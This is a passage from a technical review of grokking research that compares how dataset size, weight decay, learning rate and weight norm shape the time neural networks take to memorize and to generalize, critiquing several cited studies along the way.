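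But range can't explain the exponent of 0.7. At the same 0.785 bits per weight, Nguyen and Reddy's largest dataset would fill about a fifth of their network's capacity, where the transformer's law behaves like D^3.2, yet they saw no such steepening. The difference must come from the networks, the training or the definition of memorization time, which differ in many ways. Song and Ye used dropout and strong weight decay, while Nguyen and Reddy used almost no weight decay. Song and Ye also waited for 99% accuracy, so a few slowly learned examples could lengthen the measured time. Nguyen and Reddy summed the remaining error over all of training, which gives those examples much less influence.

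The exponent determines how far the speed threshold moves when generalizing slows down. Doubling the generalization time multiplies the threshold by 2.7 if the exponent is 0.7, by 2 if it is 1, and by 1.24 if it is 3.2. Researchers cannot yet use a growth law from one network to predict the threshold in another.

### How real labels differ from random ones

All of these measurements depend on the assumption that a network memorizes random labels much as it would memorize data with a rule. Varma and colleagues point out, however, that in modular addition a network can store a single answer for both a + b and b + a, since they are equal. It can't do this with random labels, because the two orders usually get different labels.

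Storing a + b and b + a as one entry saves little near the efficiency threshold. With 1,000 of the 12,769 sums in the training set, only about 8% have their reversed version there too, so the shortcut saves about 4% of the entries. With half of all the sums, it would save about 25%. Song and Ye used division, which doesn't allow this shortcut because a/b and b/a usually differ, but their comparison has another weakness. They randomized the inputs as well as the labels, so even the position of the division sign held a random symbol. They caution that two datasets with equal information content need not be equally hard to learn.

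Arpit and colleagues found broader differences between real and random data. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 different starting points and recorded which examples it got right. For many real images, the network was right almost every time or wrong almost every time, which suggests that some images fitted simple patterns and others did not. Results on random data were much less consistent. They also measured how strongly the loss during training depended on each example, and found that it depended on nearly all the examples in random data but only some in real data. This difference remained even when they gave each real image its own label, so that the network had to tell all of them apart.

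They also found that dropout can hinder the fitting of noise without harming generalization on real data. Song and Ye used dropout in both kinds of run, which may have made memorization look slower than it would be on real division problems, where the examples have something in common. If so, the predicted prime of 168 is too low.

Random-label runs help explain why measurements of memorization vary so much between seeds. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same photographs with the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but their predictions on new images became more confident and more conflicting as training went on. There are evidently many ways to memorize the same data, which fits the wide range of norms that Varma and colleagues found.

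On real data, the amount a network memorizes can also fall as the dataset grows. Morris and colleagues found that as the dataset grew, language models stored more information about particular passages until they had nearly reached their storage capacity, and then stored less. They attribute the decline to the models replacing this information with more general knowledge. Experiments with random labels can't reproduce the decline because random labels leave nothing general to learn.

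Song and Ye acknowledge that their T_gen may include some memorization, because they measured it on ordinary training runs. A better measurement would track memorization and rule learning separately in the same network. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes a simple network trained on some examples labeled by a rule and others labeled at random, with a separate error for each kind. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) instead attaches a few random bits to every answer in a task that has a rule.

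*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an image classifier an extra output layer trained to predict a random label for each training image. With 1,024 units, this layer succeeded only on small subsets of a 50,000-image dataset, but a larger layer reached 100% accuracy on the full set. If the layer's size were fixed while the dataset grew, memorization would therefore appear to fall only because the layer was too small to fit all the labels.

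## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

Training a network on random labels shows how long it takes to memorize the data. Whether the network memorizes or generalizes first also depends on the generalization time, T_gen, which in modular arithmetic falls as the dataset grows.

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 with training sets of different sizes. With 1,000 or 1,500 sums, it never reached 50% test accuracy. With about 2,000, it generalized perfectly after roughly 3,500 steps, and with larger training sets the time to generalize fell to about 500 steps. The network fitted its training data within 400 to 500 steps at every size, so the delay between fitting and generalizing shrank almost entirely because the network generalized sooner.

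Zhu and colleagues call the smallest dataset that produces generalization the critical data size. The threshold they observed may depend on how long they trained, since each of their results took under three hours on one graphics card, while Varma and colleagues' run on 1,532 sums needed about 18 million epochs. The number of epochs needed also differs between networks. Nanda and colleagues' network took around 10,000 epochs on nearly twice as many sums, with the same learning rate and weight decay as Varma and colleagues used.

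Zhu and colleagues also induced grokking on film reviews by multiplying the starting weights by ten and weakening weight decay. As the dataset grew, memorizing took more steps, final test accuracy rose gradually from about 67% to 80%, and T_gen leveled off at around 400,000 steps. These step counts are hard to compare because networks that end at 67% and 80% accuracy have not learned the same thing.

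### A power law for generalization time

Kataria measured how fast T_gen falls. The networks had two hidden layers and no attention, and learned addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97 with full batches. Kataria trained every combination of two tasks, three network widths, four training fractions (30%, 50%, 70% and 97% of the table), four learning rates and four weight decays. That makes 384 runs, of which 28 diverged and 297 generalized within the budget of 150,000 steps. The best fit to those 297 was

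T_gen ∝ width^(−0.27) × (training fraction)^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the training data therefore makes generalization about four times as fast and, since each full-batch step costs twice as much, roughly halves the total computation.

The data exponent is similar for the two tasks, at −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in log T_gen, and 82% when the effect of each setting can depend on the others. In that larger fit, the data exponent changes with the learning rate. If the logarithms are natural, the exponent is about 1.7 more negative at the lowest learning rate than at the highest, which is 30 times larger. Kataria interprets the interaction term between learning rate and dataset size as showing that high learning rates help more on large datasets, but its positive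 sign means that they help less.

### What the budget and the single seeds do to the fit

The fit leaves out 59 runs that had not generalized when training stopped. According to the fitted law, such runs should be most common at small training fractions. Leaving them out makes generalization on small datasets look faster than it is, so the true exponent is probably more negative than −2.04.

For example, suppose three runs at one dataset size take 10,000, 20,000 and 80,000 steps because of differences the formula doesn't capture, and halving the data makes each run eight times slower. The new times are 80,000, 160,000 and 640,000 steps, but only the fastest run finishes within the budget. The geometric mean time of the finished runs appears to rise from about 25,000 to 80,000 steps, a factor of 3.2 instead of 8, and the fitted exponent is −1.7 instead of −3.

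Kataria's results at different test thresholds agree with this. An 85% threshold keeps 301 runs and gives an exponent of −2.15, while a 99% threshold keeps 287 and gives −1.88. Runs also reach a stricter threshold later, so censoring may not fully explain the difference. Kataria also fit a model to all 356 completed runs, but reports only that the signs of its coefficients agree.

Using one seed per setting is less of a problem for estimating the exponent than for deciding which settings generalize at all. When Kataria repeated ten settings with five seeds each, the median spread in T_gen was 8% of the mean, whereas the fitted law gives an elevenfold difference between the smallest and largest training fractions. However, one of the repeated settings used 97% of the division table and the strongest weight decay, so it should have been among the easiest, yet one of its five seeds failed to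 generalize.

This weakens the paper's other main claim, a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1. Nearly every run at or above that value generalized, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that the memorizing solution is stable below the boundary, so longer training wouldn't help. But according to the fitted law, cutting weight decay from 1 to 0.1 makes generalization 4.4 times slower. A run that takes 40,000 steps at a weight decay of 1 would need about 175,000 at 0.1, and would count as a failure. In one of Kataria's repeated settings with a weight decay of 0.1, all five seeds generalized, after about 13,000 steps on average. The boundary is better understood as an observed threshold that would move with a longer training budget.

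### A steeper rise on small datasets

Kataria's smallest training fraction was 30%, or about 3,830 sums modulo 113. On smaller datasets, T_gen rises much more steeply than Kataria's power law would give. With training sets near 25–30% of the shuffle table, Power and colleagues found that removing another 1% of the table raised T_gen by 40–50%, compared with about 8% under Kataria's law. Their measurements correspond to a local power-law exponent of about −10.

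That comparison mixes different tasks and networks, but addition modulo 113 alone shows a similar gap. Nanda and colleagues' network needed 10,000 epochs on 3,830 sums. With an exponent of −2.04, that would rise to about 65,000 epochs on 1,532 sums, but Varma and colleagues' run took 18 million. The average exponent between the two results is about −8, though there is only one run at each size and the slower one may have had an unlucky seed.

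Varma and colleagues describe the rise as faster than exponential. Power and colleagues call it exponential, and *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) cites earlier work for the same law. That paper suggests that a network finds the rule by a random walk across a barrier, which would make the time this takes exponential, as it is for some chemical reactions. However, the paper reports no clear dependence on sample size for one of its own training algorithms.

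These descriptions may be compatible. A curve that is nearly vertical at a threshold and flattens out far above it can look like a power law, an exponential or something steeper, depending on the range of dataset sizes. Kataria fitted only a power law, and the four training fractions span only a factor of 3.2. An exponential that matches the fitted power law at training fractions of 30% and 97% would differ from it by less than 40% at fractions of 50% and 70%.

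### A solvable case in which the delay diverges

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) derives such a curve exactly enough to show why it is steep. Each input is a list of random numbers, and the correct output is their sum after each is multiplied by a hidden weight. The network has one adjustable weight per input number and learns to match the hidden weights by gradient descent without weight decay. An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a small cutoff.

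Let r be the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. When r is below 1, there are more examples than unknown weights, and the network always finds the rule in the end. The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing is approximately

delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

The delay arises because a finite training set does not cover all directions of the input space equally well. Let ν be the variance of the training inputs in some direction. Gradient descent shrinks the squared error in that direction as e^(−4ηνt), so the error falls slowly in poorly covered directions, where ν is small. The training loss multiplies the squared error in each direction by ν, so these directions contribute little to it, whereas the test loss weights all directions equally.

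The smallest value of ν is (1 − √r)², and late in training only directions close to this minimum still matter. The formula then follows from three facts:

1. The test loss is about 1/(1 − √r)² times the training loss.
2. Both losses fall at roughly the rate 4η(1 − √r)².
3. The delay is the time the test loss needs to make up the gap, which is the logarithm of the factor in step 1 divided by the rate in step 2.

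At r = 0.5, the test loss is 12 times the training loss. At r = 0.9, it is 380 times the training loss, and both fall more than 30 times as slowly. For 1,000 input dimensions and a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives:

| r | Training examples | Delay in steps | Local exponent of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,333 | 194 | −2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 716 | −3.4 |
| 0.8 | 1,250 | 10,100 | −10.4 |
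| 0.9 | 1,111 | 56,400 | −21.6 |

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 44% of the examples and makes the delay 79 times as long. As r approaches 1, the delay goes to infinity. When r is above 1, the training inputs don't vary in some directions, so the network never corrects its error in those directions.

The exponents in the last column include both Kataria's −2 and the −10 of Power and colleagues, so one smooth curve can produce both. This doesn't show that their networks follow the same formula.

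The linear network also has no memorizing circuit for a generalizing circuit to replace. Its test loss falls smoothly, and test accuracy jumps only because the loss passes the cutoff, so Levi and colleagues call the jump an artifact of how accuracy is defined. A diverging delay is therefore poor evidence that two solutions are competing.

In this model, the threshold r = 1 is also the capacity threshold, because a linear network with 1,000 weights can fit arbitrary answers to at most 1,000 examples. The transformers used for addition modulo 113 probably have enough capacity to fit every sum in the table, so if their delay diverges as the dataset shrinks, the reason must be different.

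Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, study a linear classifier that does have separate memorizing and generalizing solutions. It is trained on noisy points that all have the same label. It can generalize by always giving that label, or memorize by finding a direction in the noise that happens to separate the training points from the origin. For large datasets, such a direction exists when r is above 1/2 but not when it is below. If the noise is strong and r is just below 1/2, training can follow the memorizing solution for an arbitrarily long time before leaving it. Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in other networks also happens near a point where the two solutions exchange stability, but they have not shown this for modular arithmetic.

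For finite datasets, the number of examples may determine only how likely generalization is. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, analyze a one-dimensional classifier that reaches zero test error only if the average of its training inputs is close enough to zero. With a margin of 0.1, this happens for about 20% of datasets with two examples per class and, by a normal approximation, about 84% with 100 per class. The delay before generalization diverges for datasets whose average is just inside the margin. Some variation between runs with the same number of examples may therefore come from the choice of examples rather than the starting weights.

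### When more data slow generalization

In all of these cases, more data makes generalization faster or at least no slower. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* reports a task in which adding data eventually slows generalization. The task is to fill in a Needleman–Wunsch matrix, a table of scores used to align two DNA sequences. Each cell is the largest of three sums, computed from the cells above, to the left and diagonally above-left. Two five-letter sequences give a 6 × 6 matrix, and there are about a million such pairs.

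The researchers trained small transformers on between 200 and 100,000 pairs, with 160 examples in each batch and at most 50,000 steps. An answer counted as correct only if the whole matrix was right, and T_gen was the first step at which the network solved at least 79 of 80 validation examples. T_gen was lowest at an intermediate dataset size. Above that size, networks took longer both to fit the training data and to generalize. The same pattern appeared with three to eight layers and with several batch sizes, though the dataset size that minimized T_gen changed.

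For ordinary three-digit multiplication, T_gen fell as the dataset grew and then stayed roughly level instead of rising. But when the network had to write out the partial products of a four-digit multiplication, larger datasets again increased T_gen. For tables of edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one string into another, T_gen was also lowest at an intermediate dataset size.

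As with memorization time, the trend depends on the unit. Larger datasets took more steps to learn the matrices but fewer epochs. Because the batch size was fixed, computation is proportional to the number of steps, so the larger datasets did require more of it. The average times leave out runs that did not succeed within 50,000 steps, and a dataset size stays in the comparison if even one of its five runs succeeded. This can make a size look faster than it is, particularly near the smallest sizes that allow generalization, so the best size is less certain than the slowdown above it.

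### The random-suffix probe

To separate learning the rule from memorizing examples, the researchers added four random bits to the end of each matrix and kept them fixed during training. The rule can't predict these bits, so the network has to memorize them. Accuracy on these bits therefore provides a baseline for how quickly the same network memorizes.

On small datasets, the network fitted the matrices and the suffixes at about the same rate while validation accuracy stayed low, as one would expect if it was storing both. On larger datasets, it fitted the 36-cell matrices before the four random bits. Early in learning, the three accuracies roughly followed

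training accuracy on matrices ≈ validation accuracy + training accuracy on suffixes

If the network gets 30% of new matrices right and has stored 20% of the suffixes, it gets about half of the training matrices right. This suggests that it learns the rule and stores examples at the same time. That would also explain why adding examples near the dataset size where generalization begins can make the whole training set faster to fit, since even part of a rule reduces what the network has to store.

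Memorizing the suffixes took longer as the dataset grew. If the network also has to memorize whatever its partial rule doesn't yet explain, this could slow learning on large datasets. However, the probe doesn't measure how much of this memorization happens in the matrices themselves, and the same argument seems to apply to multiplication, where learning didn't slow.

### Cellular automata and accidental clues

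To find out why tasks differ, the researchers used elementary cellular automata, in which a row of zeros and ones changes step by step. The next value of each cell depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Given a row of 20 cells, a transformer had to write the next eight rows. The format and the training settings were the same for every rule, but the results were not:

| Rule | What a cell becomes | T_gen as data are added |
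|---|---|---|
| 110 | An irregular function of all three cells | Falls, then stays level |
| 90 | 1 if its two neighbors differ, otherwise 0 | Falls, then rises |
| 150 | 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1 | Rarely generalizes within the budget |

The proposed explanation is that a rule is easier to learn when part of the input gives some information about the answer. Under Rule 110, knowing one of the three cells provides up to 0.094 bits. Under Rule 90, two cells determine the answer completely but one cell provides no information, so a network can't improve by learning half of the rule first. Under Rule 150, even two cells provide no information.

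This holds for all possible rows taken together, but in a small random sample, some cells match the answer slightly more often than chance, which provides a weak clue. As the dataset grows, these accidental patterns fade and learning slows.

The researchers tested this by adding clues to the training data. They trained on rows with 13 to 15 ones and still tested on ordinary rows. In a row with 14 ones, a cell with a 1 on its left becomes 1 under Rule 90 32% of the time, compared with 74% for a cell with a 0 on its left. The left neighbor alone now helps predict the cell's next value, although the rule is unchanged. On large datasets, networks trained on such rows generalized to ordinary rows in far fewer steps.

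They also removed the accidental clues from a 2,000-row dataset by choosing inputs that balanced out, while keeping the target rows the same. Over nine runs, the network took longer on average to fit the balanced data. This supports the explanation, but balancing also changed how similar the inputs were to each other, and the experiment measured how long the network took to fit the data, not whether it generalized.

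The accidental clues may be too weak to account for the whole slowdown. By the usual statistical estimate, one cell in 2,000 random rows provides only around 0.001 bits of accidental information, about a hundredth of what Rule 110 provides. Nobody has measured comparable clues in the alignment matrices.

Independent evidence supports the effect more clearly than it supports the explanation. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Data, Faster Training* that repeating a smaller dataset can take less computation than training on a larger one, across several algorithmic tasks, architectures and optimizers. They also attribute this to biases in small samples, but argue that the biases help the network's layers grow at suitable rates. On parity tasks, which resemble Rules 90 and 150, their speedup remained after they removed the single-input clues, so those clues are at most part of the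 reason.

### Coverage and the number of possible answers

Dataset size can mean the number of examples or the fraction of the table they cover, and the two have different effects. Song and Ye fitted a law to half-filled tables of increasing size, in which T_gen falls as p^(−0.45). The number of pairs grows as p², so T_gen falls as D^(−0.22), and doubling the number of examples by using a larger table shortens it by only about 14%. In Kataria's networks, doubling the fraction of a fixed table shortened T_gen by about 75%. The networks differ, but the gap suggests that coverage matters much more than the number of examples.

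*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports how much of the table of possible examples a transformer with 11,856 weights needs in its training data to generalize. The tasks combine several digits and keep the remainder after division by M, so there are M possible answers. A run counted as a success if it reached 70% accuracy on held-out examples, whether or not generalization was delayed. For sums of two products, the model needed about 10% of the table when M was 7 and 20–40% when M was 10.

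At 20% coverage, all ten seeds succeeded with M = 8, compared with four of ten with M = 10. Replacing the sum of products with a product of sums at the same M changed the number of successes by at most one. In a table a tenth of the size, the pattern appeared only at high coverage. At 30% coverage of that table, no seed succeeded with M = 5, and all ten did with M = 6.

The conclusion that the number of answers matters more than the operation has limits, because the operation can matter a great deal even when the number of answers is fixed. Power and colleagues compared many operations with 97 possible answers each. Symmetric operations, such as addition, tended to need less data than related asymmetric ones, such as subtraction, and the network never generalized on one cubic polynomial.

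The other problem is that every run trained for the same number of epochs with 16 examples per batch, so a run with 40% coverage got eight times as many steps as a run with 5%. The apparent coverage requirement may therefore be partly due to low-coverage runs getting too few steps. This doesn't affect comparisons between different M at the same coverage.

### Constant efficiency and changing time

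The direction in which T_gen moves depends on the task, and often on the range of dataset sizes:

| As data are added, T_gen... | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Falls | Modular addition and division, combining shuffles, the linear estimator |
| Falls, then stays level | Direct three-digit multiplication, Rule 110 |
| Stays level above the threshold | Predicting Markov chains in context |
| Falls, then rises | Alignment matrices, edit-distance tables, Rule 90 |

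The fall in T_gen in modular addition is compatible with the efficiency theory, in which the generalizing solution has the same norm at every dataset size. Efficiency describes a finished solution, whereas T_gen depends on how strongly training pushes the network towards it. In the toy network with a D_crit of 750, the squared norm of the lookup table exceeds that of the rule by 60 at 800 examples and by 2,700 at 3,000. The rule is equally efficient in both cases, but switching to it reduces the squared norm by 45 times as much on the larger dataset.

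Generalization was about 1,800 times slower with 1,532 sums than with 3,830. If the speed of the switch were proportional to the saving in norm, generalization would have been only about four times slower. The saving therefore can't be the whole explanation unless D_crit for the slower run was extremely close to 1,532.

The linear estimator's generalizing solution is always the same set of hidden weights, with the same norm and outputs, but the delay is 79 times longer at r = 0.9 than at r = 0.5.

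The prediction from comparing speeds also depends on how T_gen varies with D. When memorization time is proportional to D and T_gen is constant, doubling T_gen doubles the speed threshold. If T_gen instead falls as D^(−2), doubling it at every D raises the threshold by only 26%, because the added examples also speed up generalization. If T_gen rises as fast as memorization time, as might happen in a task like Rule 90, adding data may never make generalizing faster than memorizing.

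## How weight decay and learning rate set the grokking time

Generalization time also depends on the weight decay λ and the learning rate η. Experimenters choose both, so a measured dataset threshold partly reflects their choices.

### The norm-contraction law

The simplest theory treats the grokking delay as the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights. Each training step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ and then adds a gradient update. Suppose the gradient is negligible once the network fits its training data. Each step then multiplies the squared norm P² by (1 − ηλ)², or about 1 − 2ηλ, so after t more steps

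P² = P₁² × e^(−2ηλt)

where P₁ is the norm at the time of fitting. If the network generalizes when its norm has fallen to P₂, then

delay ≈ ln(P₁²/P₂²) / (2ηλ)

With a learning rate η = 0.001, weight decay λ = 1 and a squared norm that falls from P₁² = 3,900 to P₂² = 300, the delay is 2.56/0.002, or about 1,280 steps. Halving η or λ doubles the delay. Doubling P₁² adds only about 350 steps, because the delay depends on the logarithm of P₁²/P₂². Dataset size does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the delay only by changing P₁ or P₂.

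Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argued in *Omnigrok* (2023) that weight decay takes time proportional to 1/λ to bring the weight norm down to a level where networks generalize. Truong, Truong and colleagues stated the law with the logarithm, up to a constant factor, in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) and tested it in 293 training runs.

If the gradient were negligible throughout, as the derivation assumes, the network would never generalize. Weight decay would shrink all the weights by the same factor, which in a homogeneous network changes the size of the logits but not which answer has the highest one. The gradient must therefore at some point turn the weights towards the rule. The law can still give the right delay if the weights turn as fast as they shrink.

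### Testing the dependence on weight decay

Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on half of the sums modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten seeds at each weight decay. The fourth column converts the rescaled delays they report into steps, and the last column applies the formula above to their measured norms.

| Weight decay (λ) | Runs that generalized | Mean generalization time | Delay after fitting | Delay from the formula |
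|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 3,950 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,150 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 990 | 1,140 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 | – | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

For weight decays between 0.1 and 1, the formula matches the measured delay to within about 20% without any fitted constant. This is good agreement for such a crude derivation, but the formula can't forecast the delay because P₂ is known only after the network has generalized.

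On a log-log plot of the same four rows, total generalization time has a slope of −0.79, while the delay alone has a slope of −1.09. The difference comes from the time needed to fit the training data, which rises from about 600 steps at λ = 0.1 to about 1,100 at λ = 1. At λ = 1, fitting takes more than half of the total time, so increasing weight decay further can't shorten the total by much.

Truong and colleagues also noticed that total time falls only sixfold over this range instead of tenfold. They explain this by saying that stronger weight decay compresses the logarithm of the norm ratio, but in their table the logarithm grows from 1.94 to 2.28. The time spent fitting the data seems to be a better explanation, because their straight-line fit gives a total of about 900 steps plus 1,180/λ, and the networks took close to 900 steps to fit their data.

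This resolves much of the apparent conflict between the predicted λ^(−1) and Kataria's λ^(−0.64), which describes total time. A fixed fitting time flattens the slope. Leaving out runs that exceed the training budget also flattens it, because these runs are most common at weak weight decay. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, also found a shallow slope for total time. In a four-layer transformer on the same task, total time fell from 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 to 83 at λ = 2, with a fitted exponent of −0.76. An exponent near −1 is therefore the better estimate for the delay, and one between about −0.6 and −0.8 is better for total time in experiments like these.

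### The learning rate and the size of the task

The law fits less well when the learning rate changes. At a weight decay of 1, the mean generalization time of Truong and colleagues' networks rose from 840 steps at η = 0.002 to 100,350 at η = 0.0001. The law predicts a 20-fold increase, but the time rose about 120-fold, an exponent of −1.6. They cite a straight-line fit against 1/η, with an R² of 0.92, as confirmation, but that line gives negative times at the two highest learning rates. Kataria's exponent for the learning rate was −0.50, so the two exponents fall on opposite sides of the predicted −1.

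Truong and colleagues also changed the modulus. They trained on half the table at seven primes from 53 to 127, so the training set grew from about 1,400 sums to 8,060. The delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585. The squared norm at the time of fitting also fell, from 5,366 to 3,207, while the squared norm after generalization rose from 188 to 428.

The norm at fitting fell even though the network had more sums to store. The larger datasets took over four times as long to fit, which gave weight decay longer to act, and the networks may already have been using part of the rule. This doesn't contradict the efficiency theory, because P₁ is the norm at one moment in training and need not equal the norm of a finished lookup table.

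The shrinking norm ratio accounts for only part of the shorter delay. From the smallest prime to the largest, the predicted delay falls by 40% and the observed delay by 72%. Truong and colleagues emphasize the correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed delays, but a high correlation can coexist with a large error in the size of the effect. Similarly, replacing addition modulo 97 with multiplication makes the delay 3.5 times as long, although the logarithm of the norm ratio is only 1.2 times as large.

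### How fast the norm really falls

These networks were trained with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Its updates can therefore stay fairly large after the gradient has become small. These updates restore some of the norm that weight decay removes, so the norm falls towards a positive value rather than zero.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting rate in a later paper from the same group, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. For each of 39 runs with one-layer transformers, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the squared norm over the period between fitting the training data and generalizing. The median slope was 0.24 × 2ηλ, so the norm fell at about a quarter of the rate predicted by the simple derivation. The factor was 0.21 for a network without attention, and 0.18 and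 0.37 for two versions of a two-layer transformer.

In the earlier paper, the group reported a rate of about 1.4ηλ, nearly three times the new figure of 0.48ηλ. Part of the gap comes from the form of the fit. The earlier fit measured how fast the norm approached a floor, whereas the later one used a straight line, which averages over the curve as it flattens. But a squared norm that started at 3,900 and approached a floor of 300 at the earlier rate would still have an average slope of about 1.2ηλ over 1,000 steps, so the networks must have behaved differently too. In the later paper's main setting, their squared norm was about 11,900 when they fitted the data, three times the earlier value.

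The dependence on ηλ is better established than the constant in front of it. After calibrating the rate and the final norm on one setting, Truong and colleagues predicted the delays of 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The average error was 17.7%, although the delays spanned a factor of 41. When they also changed the architecture and the modulus, the average error rose to 23.3% over 46 runs, and the error reached 67% at a modulus of 53. Comparing dataset sizes would therefore require recalibrating the law at each size.

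They also measured how far the weights had turned since fitting the data. In six runs that generalized, the angle passed about 47° on the way to generalizing. In three runs with the norm frozen after fitting and three with weight decay switched off, no network generalized and the angle stayed between about 10° and 13°. In ordinary training, the weights evidently shrink and turn together. Freezing the norm stopped both, at least within the length of the experiment.

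### Holding the norm fixed

In ordinary training, the weight norm falls steadily after the network fits its data, so anything that happens at a consistent time also happens at a consistent norm, whether or not the norm causes it. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that networks without attention grok at a consistent norm. On addition modulo 59, the networks generalized at a norm of about 55 or 56 whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the addition table. At a weight decay of 3, changing the learning rate tenfold changed the grokking time sevenfold but the norm at grokking by under 1%. It looks as if the norm has to fall to a threshold before the network generalizes.

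To test this, they rescaled all the weights after every step, which held the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value at grokking. The runs were otherwise matched, with the same starting weights and training examples. If there were a threshold, networks held above it would never generalize. In fact, they generalized at whatever norm they were held at, only later:

| Held norm relative to the usual norm at grokking | Median steps, network without attention | Median steps, attention network without LayerNorm |
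|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

In the network without attention, grokking time grew as e^(7.6ρ), where ρ is the ratio of the fixed weight norm to the usual norm. Raising ρ by 0.1 therefore roughly doubled the time, though the growth slowed above ρ = 1.25. The coefficient of ρ was similar across four moduli from 41 to 71, averaging 7.5, and was about 15 in the network with attention.

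The experiment shows that the norm affects how fast the network generalizes, which the regularity in free training could not show. It also shows that no single norm is necessary for generalization. The researchers needed the longer training budget to see this, because no network held at ρ = 1.30 generalized within 20,000 steps, and they had earlier concluded that this norm prevented generalization. The high norm of the frozen networks in the previous paper, more than twice the level at which free runs generalized, may also have only delayed generalization.

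Holding the norm high also makes each update smaller relative to the weights, as a lower learning rate would, but this can explain only a little of the result. Raising the learning rate eightfold at a fixed norm shortened the grokking time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. Raising the norm by a factor of about 1.5, from 0.85 to 1.30 times its usual value, made the grokking time 19 times as long.

The exponential helps explain why the contraction law works in free training. At high norms, the network generalizes so slowly that most of the delay is the time weight decay takes to bring the norm down. The exponential also suggests why the learning rate matters more in free training, where it sets how fast the norm shrinks as well as how fast the network learns. A single rescaling had little effect, presumably because the norm soon returned to its usual path.

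Below the usual norm, the speedup looked the same as that from stronger weight decay, so the evidence that the norm has a separate effect comes from the delays at norms above the usual one. The norm can also be too low. At a modulus of 31, networks held at ρ = 0.85 fitted their training data but did not generalize within the training budget.

LayerNorm, a standard component of transformers, largely removes the effect. It rescales a layer's internal values to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before it by a constant hardly changes what the network computes. When Truong and colleagues added LayerNorm to the attention network, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training fractions. Only the norm of the last weight matrix, which still sets the size of the logits, stayed nearly constant. Holding any one group of weights at a chosen norm changed the grokking time by at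 most a factor of about two. The total norm is therefore a useful indicator of when grokking will happen only in networks where it controls the size of the output.

### A case with proved bounds

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) studied ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, in the case where the model has more adjustable weights (m) than training examples (D). They proved that the model fits the training data early, fails on new examples for a long time and eventually generalizes.

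In a model with m weights, D training examples constrain at most D directions in weight space. Gradient descent quickly corrects the errors in those directions, which is enough to fit the data. The gradient is zero in the other directions, so the random starting weights remain there. Only weight decay shrinks them, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. In Levi and colleagues' linear network, which had no weight decay, the errors in these directions never went away.

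For random Gaussian inputs of average squared length 1 and starting weights of variance 1, the bounds are

time to fit ≤ D × ln(14m/ε) / (2ηs)

time to generalize ≥ ln((m − D)/(8mε)) / (2.02ηλ)

where ε is the error that counts as success in both cases, and s measures how well the examples cover their least covered direction. (It is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the inputs' matrix of products, and for large matrices it is close to (1 − √(D/m))².) With m = 1,000, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01, the bounds give:

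| Training examples (D) | Fits the data by step | Generalizes no earlier than step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 590 | 12,200 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| 200 | 4,600 | 11,400 |

More data shortens the guaranteed delay here mainly because fitting takes longer, while the bound on generalization time hardly changes. Experiments by Xu and colleagues agreed with this. In modular addition, more data also shortens the delay, but mostly because the network generalizes sooner. Researchers who report only the delay can't distinguish these two cases.

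To prove that the model eventually generalizes, Xu and colleagues also need the number of examples to grow as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε requires four times as many examples. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

The experiments with these settings are less like grokking in modular addition than they look from the curves. The correct outputs have a variance of 1/m, or 0.001, so a model that always answers zero already has an error below the cutoff of 0.01. The long delay is the time weight decay needs to erase the random starting weights. The model has no lookup table that a general rule could replace. The result proves that weight decay can set the delay, but not that it does so in the same way in a transformer.

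### Two theories of what weight decay does

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, describes a different role for weight decay. In a two-layer network, the output layer first fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. Without weight decay, this fit would leave hardly any error from which the hidden layer could learn better features. Weight decay keeps the output layer from fitting perfectly, and when the weight decay λ is small, the signal that reaches the hidden layer is proportional to λ. In an experiment, networks trained on 40% of the sums modulo 71 grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it.

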